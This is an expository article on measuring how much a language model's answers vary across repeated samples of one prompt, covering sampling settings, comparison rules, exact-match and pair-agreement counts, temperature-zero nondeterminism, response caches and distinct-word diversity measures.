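# Measuring how much a language model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated

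## What repeated samples are and what can be compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no single fixed answer to most prompts. Sending it the same question ten times may produce ten identical replies, ten rewordings of one reply, or replies that contradict each other. To measure that variation, a researcher collects a *response set*, which is N responses drawn independently from one model, for one prompt, under fixed settings. "Independently" means that the model's input for each response includes none of the earlier responses. The researcher then computes a number for how similar the responses are.

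People measure this variation for different reasons. Some need reproducibility. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and those building systems for the public saw randomness as a liability. They wanted the meaning to stay the same, even if the wording changed. Others want to identify answers that are probably guesses, such as when a model gives a different capital for the same country each time. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe a family of methods that treat disagreement among sampled answers as uncertainty. Still others worry about too little variation, where a model gives everyone the same few ideas.

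Sometimes the aim of repeated sampling is only to describe what a model tends to write, which a single answer can't show. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, collected 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a prompt that left the nurse's gender open. Three other models scored the stories, which averaged 0.73 for "the nurse is female" and 0.02 for "the nurse is male".

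### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give in its standard form:

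P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Sampling a response token by token amounts to a single draw from a distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor about time and gives "Time" a probability of 0.8, then "is" 0.5, "a" 0.9, "river" 0.6, and a full stop followed by the end marker 0.7. The response "Time is a river." has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.15. Every other possible response has its own probability. Rios-Sialer pictures the responses as paths through a tree that branches at each token. As long as every path ends somewhere, the probabilities of the complete paths add up to 1.

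Nobody can write that distribution out in full, because there are far too many possible responses. The probability of any particular response also tends to become very small as responses get longer. Even if each token has a probability of 0.95, a specific 200-token response comes up only about once in 28,500 draws.

A researcher can study the distribution of a model's answers by sampling from it, usually only a few times. The people Reif and colleagues interviewed often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time is missing from about 60% of sets of ten responses (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Any figure computed from ten responses is an estimate, and a second set of ten from the same model will give a somewhat different one.

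### Temperature and top-p

Two common settings reshape the probabilities before each draw. *Temperature* flattens or sharpens them. The model first produces a raw score u for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(token) = exp(u / t) / (sum of exp(u′ / t) over all tokens)

where t is the temperature. At t = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens and higher values favour the rest. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the two limits: at zero the software always takes the likeliest token, and at infinity every token is equally likely. (Temperature zero ought to make every response identical, and in practice it often does not.)

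*Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, excludes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws only from that set. The set is larger when more continuations are plausible.

Suppose that after "Time is a" only three tokens are possible. The settings then have these effects:

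| Setting | river | thief | weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

With top-p at 0.9, "river" and "thief" together reach the threshold, so the weaver never appears, no matter how many responses are drawn. A report of how much a model's answers vary therefore means little unless it includes the sampling settings.

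Raising the temperature does not always change the substance of a model's answers, however. Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. It consistently answered Zeus, and only the phrasing varied.

Outsiders can no longer set temperature or top-p on many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave out both settings, and some values return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has developers remove both whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. The documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, lists both settings as fixed for one model. A set of responses from such a system is a sample from the distribution the provider has chosen, and outsiders can't check how the result would change at another temperature.

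When a model reasons before answering, it first samples a long working text and then the answer. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it.

### Repetition, rewording and other models

Variation between responses to one prompt is easy to confuse with other properties, such as repetition within a single response. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation. The result kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so loops tend to continue. But ten responses could each repeat a different phrase and have nothing in common. Ten copies of "Time is a river." are identical to one another, yet none contains any internal repetition.

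Rewording the prompt, for example to "Give me a metaphor for time", defines a new distribution of responses, which may or may not resemble the old one. The researchers in the study by Reif and colleagues were constantly unable to tell, while revising prompts, whether a different output came from the new wording or from chance. Sampling each version several times makes it possible to check whether responses differ more between the two sets than within each set.

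Answers can also be similar between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from repetition within one model and reports both. Two models from the Qwen family, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, returned the same sentence word for word. Neither property implies the other, since a model could always repeat one answer that no other model gives, and two models could share the same wide range of answers.

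### Ten answers about time

One of the prompts Jiang and colleagues used was "Write a metaphor about time". They drew 50 responses from each of 25 models and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reject that description. The prompt is useful whoever is right, because the answers are short and an idea is easy to tell from its wording. Here is an invented response set of ten:

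- Answers 1–3: "Time is a river."
- Answer 4: "Time is a river" (no full stop)
- Answer 5: "Time is a river that never stops."
- Answer 6: "Time flows like a river."
- Answers 7–8: "Time is a thief."
- Answer 9: "Time steals from us all."
- Answer 10: "Time is a weaver."

The number of different answers depends on how they are compared. Comparing the texts character by character gives seven, since answer 4 lacks a full stop and so differs from the first three. Ignoring case, punctuation and spacing gives six, because answer 4 then matches those three. Grouping the answers by what they compare time to gives three: a river (six answers), a thief (three) and a weaver (one). Schaeffer and colleagues label real responses in this last way, by what each one compares time to.

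All of these counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. Seven suits a test of whether software reproduces its output exactly, and three is closer to what a poet looking for fresh images would want. The count of three depends on judgement, because "Time steals from us all" never mentions a thief and a stricter reader might count it separately.

### The comparison rule and the summary

Those counts differed because the *comparison rule* changed. This rule determines whether, or how closely, two responses match. Every measure of variation also needs a *summary*, which turns all the comparisons into one figure. Hoche and colleagues divide methods for detecting uncertain answers into the same two parts. Their "operator" compares each response with every other and fills an N × N grid with the results, and their "aggregator" reduces the grid to a single score.

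The number of different answers is one possible summary. Another is *pair agreement*, the share of all pairs that the rule counts as the same. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the two summaries come out as follows:

| Comparison rule | Different answers | Pairs that match | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (same characters) | 7 | 4 of 45 | 9% |
| Normalised match (case, punctuation and spacing ignored) | 6 | 7 of 45 | 16% |
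| Same idea | 3 | 18 of 45 | 40% |

Agreement more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, even though the model's behavior is the same. Two published figures can differ for this reason alone, so it helps to know which rule and which summary produced a figure before interpreting it.

Rules for comparing wording often split a text into *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words (or characters, where specified). The two-word n-grams of "Time is a river" are "time is", "is a" and "a river". The first two also occur in "Time is a thief".

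Other rules start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts lie close together. "Time is a river." might become (0.12, −0.40, 0.07, …), continuing for hundreds of entries or more. *Cosine similarity* then gives the closeness of two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The lists (1, 0) and (2, 0) point in the same direction and score 1, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. Two answers can score high because they share a topic. Hoche and colleagues point out that "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" score as very similar, although they cannot both be true of France.

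*Entailment* is a stricter relation between statements. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Time is a river that never stops" entails "Time is a river", but the second doesn't entail the first, because a river may run dry. A rule that required entailment in both directions would therefore separate answer 5 from answer 1, even though both compare time to a river.

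*Entropy* belongs on the summary side. It measures how evenly responses spread over groups, once a comparison rule has formed the groups. If group i holds a share pᵢ of the responses, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers.

A researcher can keep the same summary and change only the rule for comparing answers. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, using sets of ten short stories per prompt, some written by people and some by four small models. They compared stories by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, by the words they shared, and by the sequences of grammatical categories they shared (an article followed by a noun, for example). Each time, they averaged the distance over all pairs. In their data, the three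 results mostly rose and fell together, and a single dimension accounted for about 86% of the variance.

That is some reassurance for anyone who can use only one rule, but it is limited because stories of several hundred words can vary in plot, vocabulary and grammar at once, whereas a model that answers "Zeus" in a dozen phrasings varies in its wording and hardly at all in what it claims. One person Reif and colleagues interviewed kept getting stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether those counted as similar. No formula can answer that, so someone has to decide which differences matter for the purpose at hand and write that decision into the comparison rule.

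## Counting exact duplicates

Exact match is the simplest comparison rule. It counts two responses as the same only if every character agrees. Applying it takes three steps, and only the first requires a decision.

To count exact duplicates, a researcher can compare the raw responses, or first normalise them to remove differences in case, punctuation and spacing. If the responses contain a definite final answer, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, the researcher can also extract the answers and compare only those.

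Next, software uses a hash function to turn each text, whatever its length, into a short code called a *hash*. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function, different texts practically never share one, even if they differ by only a comma. Finally, the software counts how often each hash occurs. This saves a lot of work on large sets because the software doesn't have to compare every pair of responses. For example, 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs but need only 1,000 hashes.

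Normalising answers before comparing them can merge answers that mean different things. Ignoring punctuation turns "1.5" into "15" and "-5" into "5", and converting to lower case merges "US" with "us". Which differences are safe to ignore depends on the task. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six models for six numbers between 1 and 49 and sorted the numbers in each reply before comparing, because order makes no difference to a lottery ticket. Mistral Large, one of the six, gave its numbers in ascending order only 27.7% of the time, so a comparison of the unsorted replies could have missed many of its repeats.

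Measured agreement can fall as a comparison includes more detail. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, gives the example of an agent that decides to escalate a case in all three runs but takes a different sequence of steps each time.

### Distinct strings, the commonest string and matching pairs

Besides the number of distinct strings and pair agreement, a common summary is the share of the response set that the commonest string makes up. Pair agreement follows directly from the counts. If the distinct strings occur n₁, n₂, … times in a set of N responses, then

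pair agreement = (sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

In the ten answers about time, one raw string occurs three times, another occurs twice and five occur once. The most common string makes up 30% of the answers, and pair agreement is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 4 of 45 pairs. Normalising adds a fourth answer to the largest group, which raises its share to 40% and the number of matching pairs to 7.

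These summaries can rank models differently. Żatuchin sent each model 200 requests. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, produced 30 distinct tickets and Mistral Large produced 24, so Sonar varied more by that count. But Sonar gave its most common ticket in 68.0% of its valid replies, and Mistral Large did so in only 26.6%. A few rare strings can raise the number of distinct strings considerably but barely change pair agreement.

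The number of distinct strings also depends on how many responses the researcher collects, since extra responses can add new strings but never remove old ones. Dividing by the number of responses does not fully solve this. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non‑deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two small, older models and divided the number of distinct responses by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.987 for both.

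The effect of temperature is clear enough in those figures. But Nicholson also treats the fraction as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer, and the two can be far apart. If thirty responses are split evenly between two strings, the fraction is 2/30, or about 0.07, even though 52% of the pairs differ. Pair agreement is a much better guide to how often two responses will match.

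### Short answers and long ones

Exact match works best when a model has few ways to express the same answer. In the newsletter essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* (2026), Benji Smith repeatedly asked five Claude models for a randomly chosen male or female name. Smith required a fixed format containing only the name, so any two replies that gave the same name were identical strings.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100 when given the simplest prompt for a male name, though the true probability of that answer could still be as low as about 97%. Asking for more variety could backfire. When Smith told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imagine a flat distribution over all female names from every culture in history, it answered "Amara" 105 times out of 105.

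Lottery tickets allow more variety, but exact match on the sorted numbers still works well. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only 8 distinct tickets in Żatuchin's 200 requests, and 101 of its replies were the same ticket. With almost 14 million possible tickets, only about one in 703 sets of 200 fair draws would contain any repeat.

However, Żatuchin's totals combine four wordings of the request, which hides how much the results depended on the wording. With two of the wordings, 96% of Luna's replies were the same ticket. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of replies to one wording and in 72% when the prompt asked for "lottery numbers".

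Long answers defeat exact match for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose that two responses which have matched so far also match at the next token with probability 0.98. This is about what happens if the model gives its likeliest token a probability of 0.99 at every step, since both responses then draw that token with probability 0.99², or 0.98. The chance that they match over n tokens is 0.98ⁿ:

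| Length of response | Chance that two responses match |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens (a name) | 94% |
| 20 tokens (a sentence) | 67% |
| 200 tokens (a long paragraph) | 1.8% |
| 1,000 tokens (a short essay) | about 2 in a billion |

The model is equally confident at each step in all four rows, so a low rate of exact matches among long responses may reflect little more than their length. Two responses that differ by even one token are not an exact match, but a measure of partial overlap would still count everything they share.

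### Comparing only the final answer

When a long response leads to a short answer, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by comparing only the answers. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes by giving five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed.

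Their measure is the *total agreement rate*, the percentage of questions on which all N responses agree. They compute it in two versions. TARr@N compares the raw text. TARa@N compares the answers that a parser has extracted, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same. For GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, the rates over ten runs included these:

| Task | Parsed answers all agree (TARa@10) | Raw texts all agree (TARr@10) |
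|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Choosing a humorous edit of a band or film name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o almost always chose the same option on the band and film names, but on college mathematics its chosen option changed at least once on half of the questions. The raw rate is zero in both cases because GPT-4o did not produce the same text ten times on any question. The models in this study are now of historical interest, but newer ones can show the same kind of gap between agreement on the option and agreement on the full text, because the two measures compare different parts of the response.

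Extracting answers introduces its own errors. Atil and colleagues warn that their parser has many hard-coded parts, and a parser that fails on an unusual phrasing can make an unchanged answer look different. Requiring a fixed format, as Smith did, reduces this risk.

Total agreement is also a strict standard. A question fails if one response out of ten differs, even though 36 of the 45 pairs still match. The rate also falls as the number of runs grows. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that outputs one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. All the labels agree in 73% of sets of three, but in only about 43% of sets of eight. For ten runs the figure would be 35%. Pair agreement would average 82% at any of these sizes. A total agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless N is reported with it.

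*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly looser standard, counting a model as consistent on a question if it chooses the same letter in at least nine out of ten runs. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), typically met that standard on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters did much better.

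Their results also show that average accuracy can hide instability. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of general-knowledge questions on which Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent fell from 79% to 50%, but its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%.

### Why responses vary at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues ran their repeats at temperature zero, so the answers should all have been identical. They often differed, which has to do with how computers add numbers.

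Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model calculates its scores for the next token from a huge number of such sums, often in a format called BF16 that keeps only two or three decimal digits.

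The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*. The number of people using the service affects the size of the batch, which affects how the chip divides up the sums and so can very slightly affect the response.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), attributes the variation to changes in batch size. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time, but the result changes when the batch size changes. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers favored, that the parallel parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order.

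They then asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response, and got 80 distinct responses. The most common occurred 78 times, so no more than 8% of pairs of responses can have matched. Yet all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the responses described Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct.

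Thinking Machines Lab then replaced some of the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. The change slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

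Such tiny rounding errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where two runs on the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several kinds of chip. The errors had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The amount of numerical noise was similar in different models, so if one model's text is less stable than another's at temperature zero, the more likely reasons are that it writes longer responses or that its top tokens more often have nearly equal probabilities.

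Models that reason before answering are especially likely to vary, because their long reasoning contains many such close calls. Yuan and colleagues tested two small reasoning models and two small non-reasoning models at temperature zero, running each on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave different responses on at least two of the 12 combinations for over 90% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. When it used FP32, a format that keeps about seven decimal digits, this fell to 2.2%.

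That model's accuracy also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations on a set of 30 competition problems. The length of its responses typically varied by about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for an ordinary Qwen model. The combinations included different hardware, so these figures may overstate the variation a user of a single server would see. FP32 also doubles the memory and time a model needs. The paper, published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, therefore proposes storing the model in BF16 and calculating in FP32, which keeps most of FP32's stability and uses 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout.

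*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels remove the variation on one type of chip, but a different type can still give a different response.

People who run a model on their own machine can control most of these conditions, unlike customers of a commercial service. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) reports 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds, in which models on local machines reproduced their own outputs 95.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for models behind commercial services.

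### Measurements on current models

Many current models have no adjustable temperature, so it is more practical to measure how much their responses vary under the settings they do accept. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Suzuki's employer sells a system designed to give reproducible assessments.

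Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's. Of the fourteen combinations, eight rejected temperature zero and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, so ordinary random sampling probably accounts for some of the variation in the other models' answers.

Each of 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met a particular requirement. The model had to return a label (such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied"), a reason and quotations from the documents. Suzuki sent every prompt five times in one day and counted the prompts on which each part of the response changed at least once. Some of the results were:

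| Model and route | Label | Passages cited | Exact quotations | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 13 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 19 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 37 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 30 | 70 |

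In the last three rows, the whole response changed on every prompt, yet GPT-6 Luna changed its label on three times as many prompts as GPT-6 Astra. Some label changes were serious. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the remaining three. Normalising did little to narrow the gap between how often the text changed and how often the substance did. It lowered the number of prompts with differing quotations by at most 6 for any model and route.

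When Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight combinations that allowed it, the number of prompts with changing labels rose in seven. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, it rose from 14 to 42. This is compatible with what Yuan and colleagues found. Longer reasoning gives the text more places to diverge, but different lines of reasoning may still reach the same conclusion, and a model that skips the reasoning may be closer to guessing. Suzuki's experiment does not test that explanation.

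The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 are for the same version of the model with the same settings, but its whole response changed on 31 prompts through one route and 2 through the other. Suzuki could not inspect either service to find out why, but tested one possible cause on a private server by running Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, with eight streams of requests arriving at once. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 responses matched those from a run that sent one request at a time. Without them, the text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Nothing else differed, so this strongly supports the explanation Thinking Machines Lab gave. The batch-invariant run took 18% longer.

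The timing of the requests also mattered. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its label within a day, but the next day its label was different on one or two prompts, depending on the route. Two of its whole responses had a 1% to 9% chance of differing within a day and an 18% to 52% chance across days. Repeats sent in quick succession may all run under similar conditions, so they can make a model look steadier than it is. Five runs are also very few. Suzuki notes that five identical responses rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

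### Cached replies

Perfect agreement can come from a *response cache*, which some services and research programs use to store each reply and return it whenever the same request comes in again. Ten requests then produce ten identical replies, but the model has generated only one of them. Pair agreement is 100%, and the effective sample size is one.

A *prompt cache*, by contrast, is mostly harmless here because it saves the model's calculations on the prompt, and the model still generates a new response each time. Suzuki found that through OpenAI's routes, two runs were equally likely to differ whether or not the service reported using a prompt cache. Through the Gemini API, reported cache use was associated with the chance of two runs differing.

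Researchers who know about a response cache can switch it off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a check in which a model named Luna made 82 judgements twice, bypassing the cache the second time. The two rounds agreed on 71 judgements and differed on 11. If the second round had used stored replies from the first, the rounds would have agreed on all 82, and the researchers would have missed this variation.

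Caching is harder to rule out with commercial services. Pinhanez and colleagues chose models they could run themselves partly because commercial services may have undisclosed caches. Żatuchin did not check whether the lottery requests bypassed any cache, and acknowledges that a cache would have concentrated the results. No model gave the same ticket every time, so a cache cannot have answered all the repeated requests, but it could have answered some of them.

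Smith states, without giving evidence, that the hundred answers of "Marcus" did not come from a cache. Another part of the same experiment provides some evidence for this. Smith put a different random 32-character string in front of each request, and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times out of 111. A cache that looks for identical requests could not have produced that result, because no two requests were identical.

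Other researchers can also add a random string to each prompt to test whether caching explains identical replies. If the replies still agree, a simple cache is not the reason. If they start to vary, the cause may be either the missing cache or the string itself, which is now part of the prompt. Across Smith's whole experiment, requests with no random text produced 288 different names, and those with 16 random characters produced 672.

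### A cheap test with one-sided results

Where caching is not a problem, exact match is useful because it takes almost no compute, needs no second model to judge the responses, and gives the same figure whenever the count is repeated on the same data. Identical responses to the same prompt also have the same meaning, so the pair agreement for raw strings is a minimum for agreement in meaning, and the number of distinct strings is a maximum for the number of different ideas. For the ten answers about time, exact match gives 9% pair agreement and seven distinct strings, while comparing the ideas themselves gives 40% agreement and three ideas.

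A mismatch between two answers is much less informative than an exact match. A count of exact duplicates treats "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as different, just as it does "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied", though only the second difference would matter to someone who relied on the answer.

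## Counting distinct words

Counting distinct words measures how many different words appear across all the responses. It takes almost as little compute as exact match, and it also accounts for partial overlap between responses.

People use "unique words" to mean either the number of distinct words in the whole response set or the number of words found in only one response. The ten answers about time contain 45 words in total and 15 distinct words, and 10 of those 15 occur in only one answer. The other five are "time", "is", "a", "river" and "thief". Without a definition, the reported number of "unique words" could be either 15 or 10.

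Dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words gives 15/45, or 0.33. Linguists call this the *type-token ratio*. A type is a distinct word, and a token here is each occurrence of a word, not the unit a language model generates.

The same division works for n-grams, and the result is called *distinct-n*. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) described it as the most widely used measure of diversity in chatbot replies. If sequences can't span two answers, the ten answers have 15 distinct two-word sequences out of 35 (0.43) and 13 distinct three-word sequences out of 25 (0.52). Longer sequences repeat less often, so the ratio tends to rise with n, and a distinct-1 score can't be compared with a distinct-3 score.

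### New words as responses are added

A researcher can also add the responses one at a time and plot how many distinct words have appeared so far. For the ten answers, in order, the curve includes these points:

| Answers so far | Running words | Distinct words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 23 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 28 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 36 | 10 | 0.28 |
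| 9 | 41 | 14 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 0.33 |

If the curve flattens, new responses are mostly reusing old words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) cites an extreme case from earlier research, Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, whose second half uses only words that appear in the first half.

The shape of the curve depends on the order of the responses, which is arbitrary for independent draws, so it is better to average over many random orders. Whichever response comes last adds only the words that no other response contains, which are "unique words" in the second sense. The ten answers have ten such words in total, so the last answer adds 10/10, or one, new word when averaged over all orders. This average is also a rough forecast of how many new words an eleventh answer would add.

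However, counting new words is a poor way to detect new ideas. Answer 9, "Time steals from us all", adds four words to the count, but the idea of time as a thief already appears in answers 7 and 8. Answer 10, "Time is a weaver", adds only one word but introduces a new idea. A single common word can also reverse an answer's meaning, as with "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied". None of the corrections below solves this problem, because they adjust for the amount of text, not its meaning.

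### Why longer texts score lower

Suppose a writer picks every word at random from the same list of 1,000, with each equally likely. The chance that a given word has still not appeared after C running words is 0.999 to the power C, so the expected number of distinct words is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^C)

After 45 running words, the number of distinct words is about 44, a ratio of 0.98. After 4,500, it is about 989, a ratio of 0.22, even though the writer has not changed. The ratio falls because every running word adds one to the denominator, but only a new word adds to the numerator, and new words run out. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers studying children's speech had the same problem decades ago, because the ratio fell as a child said more.

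Adding responses lowers the ratio of distinct words to total words, just as lengthening them does. Sets of three answers drawn from the ten about time contain an average of 7.5 distinct words out of 13.5 total, a ratio of about 0.56. The ratio for all ten together is 0.33. Comparing three responses from one model with ten from another could therefore show a large difference even if the two models were identical.

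Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had 50 responses per prompt from each model but only about three from people. They therefore rejected pooled n-gram ratios and averaged the overlap between pairs of responses. Like pair agreement, that average does not rise or fall systematically as responses are added. A researcher can still use the pooled ratio by repeatedly sampling as many responses from the larger set as the smaller one contains, but then still has to account for differences in response length.

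### Corrections for length

Liu and colleagues keep the number of distinct words but change what they divide it by. Their *expectation-adjusted distinct* score, or EAD, compares the count D with the number of distinct words that C running words would be expected to contain if all V words in a vocabulary were equally likely:

EAD = D / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C))

With V set to 1,000, the writer who draws from 1,000 words scores about 1 at either length, as intended. But nobody knows the right V for real text, and real words are far from equally likely. Liu and colleagues recommend a large shared value such as 30,522, the vocabulary size of the older language model BERT. With that value, the same writer scores 0.98 at 45 words and 0.24 at 4,500. Nearly all of the length effect remains because the correction raises any score by only about 8% at 4,500 running words.

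EAD has more effect on very large samples. Liu and colleagues tested sets of 2,000 sentences and found that as the sentences got longer, EAD stayed steady for film subtitles but fell for Twitter posts. They also asked crowdworkers to rate the output of ten chatbot methods. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.42 for the plain ratio and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on another. Liu and colleagues had told the raters to allow for length, which favours EAD because it also adjusts for length.

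Other methods estimate what the ratio would be for a fixed amount of text. Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* reviews several that researchers use on essays by language learners.

**HD-D** is the expected ratio in a random draw of n words from the text, usually 42. Software can calculate it exactly. If a word occurs f times among N running words, the chance that the draw includes it is

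1 − (ways to choose n words from the other N − f) / (ways to choose n words from all N)

The score is the sum of these chances over all the distinct words, divided by n. With n = 2, this amounts to measuring how often two randomly drawn words differ, which is one minus pair agreement, applied to words. HD-D ignores word order, so a repetition in the next sentence counts the same as one ten responses later. That suits a pooled response set, where the order of the responses has no meaning.

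**The moving-average ratio**, often called MATTR, slides a window along the text one word at a time, calculates the ratio inside each window and averages the results. The usual window is 50 words, which is longer than all ten answers about time combined. Repetitions more than a window apart don't affect the score. Words near the ends of a text also have less influence than words in the middle, because the first word falls inside only one window while a middle word falls inside 50. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, considers the method excellent for tracking changes through a long text but questionable as a score for the whole.

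**MTLD**, the measure of textual lexical diversity, turns the procedure round. Software reads along the text until the ratio of distinct to running words drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, then starts a new segment. It repeats this from the end of the text backwards. If N is the number of running words, and F is the number of segments in each direction (counting the unfinished last one as a fraction), then

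MTLD = ½ × (N / F forwards + N / F backwards)

A score of 100 means that the text typically runs for 100 words before repetition lowers the ratio to the threshold. The score is unstable for short texts. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, computes it only for conversations in which the patient produces at least 100 words.

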